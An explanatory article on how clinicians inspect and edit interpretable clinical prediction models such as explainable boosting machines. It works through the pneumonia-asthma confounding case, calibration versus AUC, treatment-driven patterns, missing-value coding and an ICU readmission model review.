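# Editing Clinical Prediction Models: How Domain Experts Inspect and Repair What a Model Has Learned

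## What is a clinical prediction model, and what does editing one mean?

A clinical prediction model uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease or will have a later event, such as death or a return to hospital. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, and it reproduces the relationships in those records. Some of those relationships would harm patients if used to guide care. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because the patients with asthma received more intensive treatment.

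Editing a prediction model means manually changing a learned relationship in the finished model. Domain experts, here usually clinicians, judge which relationships need changing. They know the field where the model will be used but need not know machine learning. They look for inappropriate patterns, which are learned relationships that should not influence the decision even if they are true of the training data.

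### From patient record to decision

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline, distinguishes two kinds of clinical prediction model. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is present now, and prognostic models estimate whether an outcome will occur later. Well-known prognostic models include the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. Clinicians use the estimates to help decide whether to refer a patient for tests, how closely to monitor them, and whether to start treatment.

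The standard example in the literature on editing is a model of pneumonia deaths from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Each patient had 46 features, which statisticians also call predictors: history, such as age and asthma; examination findings, such as temperature and breathing rate; blood tests; and signs on a chest x-ray. The model predicted a patient's probability of death to help decide where to treat them. High-risk patients would go to hospital and low-risk patients would stay at home, which is cheaper and safer for them because hospitals have their own dangers.

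A predicted probability leads to a decision only when it is compared with a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. For a patient near the threshold, a change of two or three percentage points in the estimate can change which operation is chosen.

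### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Researchers usually judge a model first by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome.

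A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models make predictions for the same ten patients, two of whom later die.

| | Risk for the two who died | Risk for the eight who survived | AUC | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% each | 1% each | 1.0 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Model B | 20% each | 20% each | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Model A ranks every pair correctly, but its predicted risks are too low by a factor of more than ten. Model B predicts the overall rate exactly but cannot distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Van Calster and colleagues give a similar example using ADNEX. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

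Real models have the same problem, though less severely. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

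Neither measure protects against an inappropriate pattern. Both compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so if asthmatic patients in the records died less often, a model that predicts a lower risk for them will tend to score better. The same is true on held-out data (records kept out of training and used for testing), as long as those records come from hospitals that treated asthmatic patients the same way. Someone has to look at what the model has learned to find the pattern.

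### The additive form

Looking is easiest when the model is a sum. An additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here y is the outcome, coded 1 if it happened and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability p. The link function g converts that probability to a scale where contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, the scale is the log-odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β0 is the same for every patient. Each fj is a shape function, a curve or table that gives the contribution of feature j at each of its values. Each fij is an interaction term that depends on two features together, and software can draw it as a heat map.

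Logistic regression, the traditional method in medicine, is the case with no interaction terms in which every fj is a straight line, fj(xj) = βj·xj. Each further year of age then adds the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. The age curve that Caruana and colleagues obtained for pneumonia is instead flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70, climbs to +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. So that logistic regression could approximate such shapes, medical experts in an earlier project had divided age into ten ranges by hand. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on features divided this way, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so the finer curves contained some real information.

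Interaction terms capture joint effects of features that no sum of separate curves can reproduce. Among the pneumonia patients, risk rose with age in those without cancer but was highest in the youngest of those with cancer. The 46 features allow 1,035 pairs, and the model used ten of them.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Caruana and colleagues called their model a GA2M. The same family now usually goes by the name explainable boosting machine (EBM), after the software that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released. Training starts from a constant, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. The algorithm then fits a very small decision tree, using one feature only, to the errors that remain, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model. It moves on to the next feature, does the same with the errors that are now left,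 and goes round all the features again and again. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, a study of earthquake damage with an unusually clear account of the method, allowed up to 5,000 rounds and added one hundredth of each tree. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and correlated features share an effect instead of the first one absorbing it. At the end all the trees for one feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, which works as a lookup table. The algorithm then picks the most promising pairs and trains their terms in a similar way. (Since February 2024, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a page of the software's documentation, the default settings no longer follow this strict rotation, and the curves may come out somewhat differently.)

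Training does not determine the height of each curve, because adding 1 to every value of the age curve and subtracting 1 from the baseline leaves all predictions the same. That change would, however, make age appear to raise everybody's risk. The software therefore centres each curve by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline. A contribution of zero then means an average contribution. For example, if one patient in ten has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3 for them, it must be about +0.03 for everyone else.

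Centring also makes terms easier to remove. Caruana and colleagues state that deleting a centred term introduces no bias into the predictions. Strictly, this is true only of the average log-odds score. The average probability can change slightly because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

### One patient, before and after an edit

The model converts the total score s into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a score of −2.2 gives about 0.10, close to the death rate in the pneumonia data.

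Suppose a patient with asthma has a baseline of −2.2 and contributions of +0.4 for age, −0.3 for asthma and −0.1 for everything else (all numbers are invented for illustration). The total is −2.2, which gives a predicted risk of death of about 10%. A clinician decides that asthma should not lower the predicted risk and removes the term. The total becomes −2.2 − (−0.3) = −1.9, and the risk rises to about 13%. If the hospital admitted patients with a predicted risk above 12%, the edit would mean this patient was treated on a ward instead of at home.

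The same edit raises a sicker patient's predicted risk of death by more. For a patient who starts at a score of 0, the risk goes from 0.50 to about 0.57, a rise of seven percentage points instead of three. In both cases, the edit multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.35.

0.13 may not be the right answer either. Once the term is removed, asthma has no effect on the score, but Caruana and colleagues hold that asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk than others if they stay out of hospital. They therefore also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the score. An editor cannot tell from the records how far to raise it, because few of the asthmatics in them went without intensive care.

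### Inspecting, validating, editing and refitting

Inspecting a model means reading its terms and comparing them with what is known about the disease. It needs no new data and leaves the model unchanged.

Validating a model means measuring its performance on patients it was not trained on. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the training data, and external validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. Collins and colleagues prefer the word "evaluation", partly because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and partly because machine-learning researchers also use "validation data" to mean the records used to tune a model.

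Editing a model means manually changing a relationship it has learned, without retraining the model. Terms that the editor doesn't change keep exactly the same values. In InterpretML, the commands that rescale or remove a term are separate from the command that trains the model, and scaling a term to zero doesn't change the baseline.

Refitting a model means training it again after changing the data, the features or the constraints. A refit can alter every curve. If the developers delete the asthma column and retrain the pneumonia model, any feature that tends to occur with asthma, perhaps chronic lung disease, can serve as a proxy and take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn more generally that adding or dropping a feature and retraining will change the graphs of the features that stayed.

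Statisticians also update models that have moved to a new setting, which is similar to editing them. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. Its risk estimates for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck were too high and too extreme, and re-estimating all its coefficients on the Austrian data improved the calibration. A simpler update adjusts only the baseline and, like an edit, leaves every other term unchanged. But the new baseline is estimated from data, whereas an editor chooses the new value by judgement and may well go against the data on purpose.

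### Readable models and explained ones

A black box is a model whose learned relationships are too complex for a person to read directly. Examples include random forests, large ensembles of boosted trees and neural networks. A random forest may use age in thousands of places, each time combined with other features, so it has no single age curve that a clinician could look up or redraw.

Common methods such as SHAP and LIME compute an explanation for such a model afterwards. They estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction by examining how outputs vary with inputs. These estimates are useful, but they are separate from the model, and Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, caution that explanations of this type are not always fully faithful to the model they describe. An additive model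 avoids this problem because the curves on the screen plot the same numbers that the software adds up to make the prediction.

The difference matters most when someone finds a fault in the model. Hsiao and colleagues describe an earlier boosted-tree model in which stronger shaking appeared to make ground movement less likely, the reverse of what physics predicts. An after-the-fact explanation can reveal such a pattern but offers no way to correct it, because changing the explanation doesn't change the model.

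The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies from case to case. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with interactions had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the earthquake data, the EBM scored 0.88 and the boosted trees 0.92. Nori and colleagues found that the EBM did as well as or better than the other methods on four of five public datasets, though they ran every method at its default settings, and one of the datasets had only 303 patients.

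People may also misread a model that is readable in principle, or not read all of it. Krúpová and colleagues point out that when a model has interaction terms, there is more than one way to divide an effect between a pair term and the two single curves, so a feature's own curve can change when a pair is added. A model's size can also make it hard to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for readmission within 30 days, with more than 4,000 terms. They did not try to go through every term, and instead showed the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

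## Why do accurate models learn patterns that should not guide care?

The asthma example comes from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh to lower the cost of medical care. Pneumonia was an obvious place to look for savings. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites estimates that 4.1 million Americans a year caught the disease outside hospital, that 1.2 million of them were admitted, and that treating an inpatient cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating an outpatient.

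*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a project whose doctors wanted a tool that a colleague could consult when unsure whether to send a patient home. They were much more concerned about labeling a patient who would die as low risk than about labeling a survivor as high risk. Their standard was that no more than about 1% of the patients the model called low risk should die. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model met that standard. The most accurate rule set in the paper classified 89.9% of the 4,352 test patients correctly, but it called nearly everybody low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. A rule set that met the standard classified only 44.6% correctly. It called 1,521 patients low risk, and 15 of them died.

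The records came from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988 and included no one treated at home, so a "low risk" patient was one who tended to survive with hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues stated that they had to assume inpatients with a very low death rate would do no worse as outpatients. They planned to check this later on a second dataset that included both inpatients and outpatients. The assumption turned out to be a bad one for patients with asthma.

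### Why the team turned down its most accurate model

The project's most accurate model was a neural network that learned to predict related outcomes, such as length of stay, alongside the main one. Caruana and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the two datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other dataset, which covered 14,199 hospital patients, its lead was only about 0.02.

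The methods looked even more similar on other measures. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including a standard neural network, on the hospital patients. The researchers used each model to select a given share of the patients as predicted survivors, then counted how many of those had died. For any share between 10% and 60%, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. A one-point difference still matters, though, when the target is a death rate of 1%.

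Another method, a rule learner, was less accurate than the network but produced if-then statements that anyone could read. It learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. In a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

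Since the rule learner had found this pattern, the network had almost certainly learned it too. Caruana and colleagues list three ways the team could have repaired it: retrain the network without the asthmatic patients, remove the asthma feature, or relabel every asthmatic patient in the training data as having died. (Relabeling would raise their predicted risk, but only by treating intensive care as equivalent to death.) The team worried more about what else the network had learned. They knew about the asthma pattern only because they could read it in a different model, and the network's greater accuracy suggested that it had picked up patterns the rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending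 them home, without anyone knowing it had learned this.

The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing a single weight from negative to zero or positive.

That choice lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. A less accurate model will make more mistakes about whom to send home, and some of those mistakes will harm patients without asthma. Cooper and colleagues, who included Caruana and several of the same researchers, argue in the 2005 paper that for a disease as common and expensive as pneumonia, even small gains in prediction would probably bring large gains in the quality and efficiency of care. The team could estimate what it lost by giving up the network, but it had no way to estimate how much harm the network's hidden patterns might do.

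The main source for the story of the rejected network is an account Caruana and colleagues wrote twenty years later. Ambrosino and colleagues describe the rule learner in detail but don't print the asthma rule. The asthma pattern is better documented, because Caruana and colleagues later found it again in the same records.

### The same records, twenty years later

In their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues kept the original split of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. The table gives each model's AUC on these patients and on the readmission data.

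| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia figures come from one test set with 451 deaths, and the table has no margins of error, so the exact order of the models means little. But the neural network had once beaten logistic regression by 0.02, and the additive model closed most of that gap. On these records, at least, the 1990s team would have lost very little accuracy by using a model it could read.

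The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more intensive care explained these two as well, but wanted someone to investigate before changing either term.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) have since measured all three effects on the same records. With the other features held constant, a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%, asthma alone lowers the prediction to 9%. A patient with all three conditions would have less than half the original odds (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.82 ≈ 0.46) and a predicted risk of about 5%. In an interview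 with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the more extreme example of a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway, whom a model would rate as low risk.

These terms are hard to interpret on their own because one of the 46 features counts the patient's chronic diseases, including asthma and chronic lung disease. Asthma therefore lowers a patient's score through its own term but raises it slightly through the count, so the asthma term alone overstates how much asthma lowers the score.

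The chest pain feature has a different problem, which is that its meaning is unclear. Its name in the 2015 paper suggests a past heart complaint, which might well lead clinicians to give a patient extra attention. But what seems to be the same item is listed by Cooper and colleagues (1997) as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If so, it is a symptom of the current illness, and perhaps it brings people to hospital earlier. A clinician needs to know which meaning is correct before deciding what to do about the term.

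### How treatment makes a danger look like protection

A short formula shows what happened with asthma. Let x stand for a patient's features. Write r₀(x) for the risk of death without a certain treatment, r₁(x) for the risk with it, and t(x) for the share of such patients who receive it. If doctors choose among patients with the same features more or less at random, the death rate in the records is

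r(x) = t(x) · r₁(x) + (1 − t(x)) · r₀(x)

An accurate model learns r(x), the risk for patients with characteristics x under the care they actually received. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to compare r₀(x), the risk without admission, with r₁(x), the risk with it. When nearly everyone with a condition is admitted, the records contain almost no information about r₀(x) for those patients.

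Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die if sent home and 8% would die if treated in intensive care, and that 95% of them go to intensive care and the rest go home. Their death rate in the records is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 8.6%. If other patients die at a rate of 11%, the model correctly learns that asthmatic patients die less often. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% would send the asthmatic patients home, where 20% of them would die.

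More records of the same kind wouldn't help. In the *North Carolina Medical Journal* interview, Caruana describes a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff never miss a dose, t(x) equals 1, and no number of records will show what happens to such patients without aspirin. (Estimating the risk without treatment takes other methods and further assumptions.)

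The same thing can change the shape of the risk curve for a laboratory value. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so risk should rise with it. In the pneumonia records, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk fell once creatinine passed 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure. They then examined three successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at one Boston hospital. In the newest version, with 76,540 hospital stays, risk peaked at a creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and dropped sharply above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

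Blood sodium showed a similar reversal in all three versions. Risk rose as sodium passed the healthy limit of 145 mEq/L but began to fall at 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145. Using a model that learned this curve to guide treatment could direct care away from the patients who had been benefiting from it.

These curves could have explanations other than treatment. A very high creatinine is also common in people on long-term dialysis, who may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just failed. Dialysis use rises at about the creatinine level where risk falls, which makes the treatment explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing cause would take prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a chosen starting point.

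Other decisions by doctors affect the data in similar ways. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, being up to two months old lowered a patient's risk score by 0.04, a bigger effect than the 0.03 increase for patients aged 90 and over. Doctors don't discharge a newborn who looks unwell, so the babies who went home were mostly healthy. The lower score is fair for a baby whom a doctor has already cleared to leave, but it would be a poor reason to discharge a baby the doctor had doubts about.

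A model may also learn from measurements taken after the decision it is meant to guide. The pneumonia database that Cooper and colleagues describe in their 1997 paper kept each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor in the emergency department doesn't yet have the later results, which may also reflect treatment given in the meantime.

### Zeros that mean "normal" or "not measured"

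The pneumonia records list a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients. According to the 1997 paper, the company that compiled the database entered a zero both when a value was in the normal range and when the chart didn't mention it. As a result, nobody can now tell which zeros stand for normal values and which for missing ones.

Caruana and colleagues discovered a gap in their data from the odd shape of the heart rate curve. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, and the curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. They checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, which includes the normal rate for most healthy adults (60 to 100). If a hospital entered a patient's true rate of 80, the model would calculate that patient's risk using a part of the curve with no data behind it, and Caruana and colleagues weren't sure what the right value there would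 be.

Blood urea nitrogen (BUN), another measure of kidney function, was also zero for most patients, and a zero lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the zero reflects a doctor's first impression of the patient, and it would lose that meaning in a hospital that tests everyone. But in the 1997 list of variables, any BUN up to 29 mg/dL is classed as normal, so many of the zeros may be ordinary test results. The danger is similar under either explanation, because a newly arrived patient whose blood nobody has tested gets the same reduction in predicted risk as one with healthy kidneys.

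In a later set of slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to give missing values their own code instead of filling them in. The model then learns a separate contribution for "not measured", which a clinician can see and question. Developers could not do this with the pneumonia database, because it had lost the distinction between measured and missing values before anyone trained a model on it.

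### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often act on cut-offs that are easy to remember. APACHE II and SOFA, two intensive care severity scores, both have a threshold at a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL. A patient's underlying risk presumably changes little between 3.4 and 3.6, but the chance of treatment may change a lot. In the formula above, t(x) jumps while r₀(x) and r₁(x) stay smooth, so the recorded risk jumps too.

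Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight treatment scenarios, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a cut-off. When doctors strictly followed a cut-off that was too high, risk rose until the cut-off and then dropped suddenly. When they followed the same cut-off loosely, risk formed a hump instead of dropping suddenly.

They also wrote tests that search a trained additive model for jumps and humps. To check a jump, they compare how well the model fits the recorded outcomes with the jump and with a straight ramp in its place. To find a hump, they look for points where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignore dips, because a dip usually marks the healthy range of a measurement.

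In the pneumonia records, risk rose quickly between a BUN of 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stayed flat up to 80. For women, the rise was more gradual, between 30 and 50, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign that doctors applied the cut-off more strictly to men. They also point to a sudden increase in risk when systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. That example fits less well, because if doctors began a helpful treatment at 80, risk should be lower below that point.

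In the 2015 pneumonia model, predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement at about 65, which changes people's activity, their insurance and how readily they see a doctor. They wonder whether the second arises because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but allow that it may be an artefact of the model. Lengerich and colleagues found jumps at 50, 55 and 60 in the oldest of three versions of the MIMIC data. These had faded in the later versions, but a jump at 80 appeared in all three. A model with that jump gives a woman a higher risk on her eightieth birthday than on the day before, although her health has not changed.

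### Very old patients and too little data

In the 2015 model, predicted risk also dropped above age 100, so a patient of 105 appeared safer than one of 95. Very few patients in the data were over 95. To see how far they could trust each part of a curve, Caruana and colleagues trained the model 100 times on different random samples of the training records and measured how much the results varied. Between ages 90 and 106, the results varied enough to be consistent with a flat line. The researchers thought the drop was probably an accident of the sample, though they mentioned that people who live past 100 may be unusually robust.

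Asthmatic pneumonia patients did die less often in these hospitals, and more data from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. The drop at age 100, however, might well disappear with more data on centenarians. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent jumps at round numbers may also come from sparse data, and they use the same kind of repeated sampling to identify which jumps are uncertain.

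### Why held-out records do not expose these patterns

In the pneumonia project, the team drew the training and test patients at random from the same hospital records, so the asthmatic patients in both sets had received the same intensive care.

In the invented example above, a model that predicts a risk of 8.6% for asthmatic patients would match the test records almost perfectly. A model that predicted 20%, their true risk at home, would appear to overestimate their risk by more than a factor of two, so the first model, which is the dangerous one, would score better on the test. Caruana makes this point in his slides, and in the 2017 talk he imagines a model trained on a million patients with thousands of good clinical features and a test AUC of 0.95. He says it would not be safe to use on patients until an expert had been able to understand and edit it.

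Testing also misses the drop in risk above age 100, but for a different reason. If the drop is an accident of the training sample, it probably doesn't occur in the test patients, so the model's predictions for centenarians will be wrong. But there are so few centenarians that these errors barely affect the AUC.

Testing a model on records from another place or period helps only if care was different there. The sodium pattern appears in all three versions of MIMIC, so a test on later patients from that hospital would have confirmed it. But the effect of BUN shrank a great deal from the oldest version to the newest. A model trained on the oldest records would probably have fitted the newer patients less well, but no one could tell from the lower score alone which curve was at fault.

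The Pittsburgh project's second dataset, which covered 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home, came closer to what the decision required. In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues counted a case as a "dire outcome" if the patient died within 30 days, had a severe complication, or went into intensive care for respiratory failure, shock or a similar emergency. An asthmatic patient whom intensive care had saved could therefore count as a bad outcome. But doctors had still chosen who went home, presumably the patients who looked least ill, so even these records provide little evidence of how a high-risk patient would do without hospital care.

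Using a model can also make its predictions false. Once a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, those patients no longer get the care that made the scores low. The mistake would first show up in the records of patients it had harmed. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues recommended carefully validating any such model, preferably in randomised trials, before doctors relied on it.

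### The same pattern can be right for one use and wrong for another

Caruana's slides describe the unedited pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer needs to predict how many customers with pneumonia will die under the care they actually receive. Each customer's risk of death under that care is r(x), which is lower in these records for people with asthma. Raising their predicted risk by hand would make the insurer's forecast less accurate.

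The database itself had such a purpose. According to the 1997 paper, the company that compiled it mainly wanted to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. A fair comparison requires estimating how many patients would have died with typical care, which for asthmatic patients included intensive care.

The patterns in this section differ in how much they depend on the use.

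| Pattern | Forecasting deaths under usual care | Deciding whom to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | Accurate | Dangerous, because it hides the risk at home |
| A BUN of zero lowers risk | Accurate while hospitals test and record in the same way | Misleading for a patient whom nobody has tested yet |
| Risk steps up at age 80 | Accurate while doctors' habits stay the same | Doubtful, because the step may come from past care |
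| Risk falls after age 100 | Probably wrong | Probably wrong |

Even the insurer's forecast is safe only while it doesn't influence care. If the insurer saw that asthmatic patients were low risk and stopped paying for their intensive care, it would make the same mistake as a hospital that sent them home.

In the *North Carolina Medical Journal* interview, Caruana claims that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong. He offers no survey to support the number, and he has spent years developing the readable models he recommends as the remedy. By "wrong" he means that the patterns are statistically true but unsuited to the model's purpose. Whether a pattern is inappropriate therefore depends on how the model is used, and nobody can remove the inappropriate patterns for every use at once. A hospital that used the pneumonia model both to plan intensive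 care beds and to decide whom to admit would need two versions, with the asthma term left as learned for planning and changed for admissions.

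## What do clinicians find, and miss, when they inspect a model?

A hospital can change the asthma term only after someone has noticed it, and few researchers have published accounts of clinicians searching a whole model for such terms. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, cite a review of 42 studies that applied explainable methods to health records. Nine of the studies used readable models, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results. Hegselmann and colleagues asked clinicians at University Hospital Münster in Germany to inspect an entire EBM and remove the parts they objected to.

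### How an inspection works

Before looking at the model, the Münster team agreed on four kinds of problematic terms: those that reproduce unfair differences in care, those that reflect how the hospital produced its data, those that contradict medical knowledge, and those whose effect nobody can understand.

It helps to put the terms in order of importance. The measure used in Münster is the average size of a term's contribution, ignoring its sign:

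importance of term j = (1/n) Σ |fj(xij)|

Here n is the number of patients and xij is patient i's value for feature j. In the earlier invented example, the asthma term contributes −0.3 for the one patient in ten who has asthma and about +0.03 for everyone else. Its importance is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 0.06, although it shifts an asthmatic patient's score by five times as much. A term that has a large effect on only a few patients therefore ranks low, and a team that runs out of time may never reach it.

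The team then looks at one graph at a time. Each graph has a curve, error bars, and a histogram of how many patients had each value. They note whether risk rises or falls, where it turns or jumps, and what the model adds for a missing measurement. Error bars widen where there are few patients, and the Münster team ignored fluctuations in those regions. Wide error bars would have given a reader reason to doubt the drop in pneumonia risk above age 100, but much less reason to doubt what the model learned about asthma.

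Once the inspectors agree on what a curve shows, they compare it with what they know about the disease and check whether any of the agreed problems applies. Finally, they decide whether to keep the term, and they record why. In Münster, inspectors could keep a term even if it had a problem.

### Eighty-five terms in four hours

The Münster model was meant to help doctors judge whether a patient was ready to leave intensive care. It predicted whether, within three days of leaving, the patient would die or need intensive or intermediate care again. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) were followed by one of these outcomes.

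The developers turned 169 recorded variables into 1,423 features, such as the lowest value of a blood test over the last day or its trend over three days. Nobody could have read that many curves. An automatic procedure cut the features to 80, and a second round added five interaction terms.

Three people inspected the result: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. They took four hours, or about three minutes per term. They kept 52 terms without objection, kept 15 despite a problem, and removed 18.

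| Problem | Terms with the problem | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data came about | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 | 7 |

(Some terms had more than one problem, and the last column was calculated by subtraction.) More than half of the terms that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The team's rule was to remove a term only if the problem was clear and affected a range of values that covered many patients. This rule keeps the team from discarding most of the model over small oddities, but it protects small groups of patients least.

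Five of the removed terms concerned partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a test of how long blood takes to clot. One of them lowered the predicted risk for patients whose highest PTT in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The lower risk came from how the hospital had previously measured PTT in heart surgery patients, so it would not hold for new patients. Finding this fault required knowledge of how the hospital ran the test, beyond general medical knowledge. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, no one had raised it before the inspection.

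Hegselmann and colleagues give the curve for median haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, as an example that contradicted medical knowledge. Predicted risk was elevated between about 25% and 28.5% but below average on either side, whereas doctors expect risk to rise steadily as haematocrit falls. They report removing this curve and one for the variation in blood carbon dioxide, but their full list of terms does not mark either as removed.

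The team kept the age curve, which rose with age as expected but had a peak at 60 that they could not explain. Researchers have linked jumps at round-number ages in other intensive care data to doctors' habits, so this peak might have deserved a closer look.

### Did removing the terms improve the model?

The model's five interaction terms were its most important terms, but the team removed them all because it found them impossible to interpret. The top one combined age with how much base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance, varied over three days. Another combined drugs for constipation with the white blood cell count. The team could see which combinations raised the risk but could not work out what that meant clinically, because doctors do not normally think about these measurements in pairs.

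The model lost its five most important terms. The table gives its performance on held-out data at each stage.

| Stage | Terms | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single features | 1,423 | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| After automatic selection | 80 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| With five interaction terms added | 85 | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After inspection | 67 | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The precision-recall area suits rare outcomes. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.057 here, which is the rate of the outcome.

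Adding the interaction terms lowered the AUC from 0.681 to 0.646. Importance measures how far a term moves the scores, and these five terms seem to have moved them in the wrong direction for new patients.

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance on the held-out data, and it did compared with the 85-term model. But the model with 80 single-feature curves had already reached an AUC of 0.681 before anyone inspected it, and its precision-recall area was higher than the final model's. The gain probably came from deleting all the interaction terms. An EBM learns these last, so deleting them should return the model to roughly where it was before they were added. The final model also had a higher AUC than the model with all 1,423 single-feature functions, as they claim, but the automatic selection had already produced that gain.

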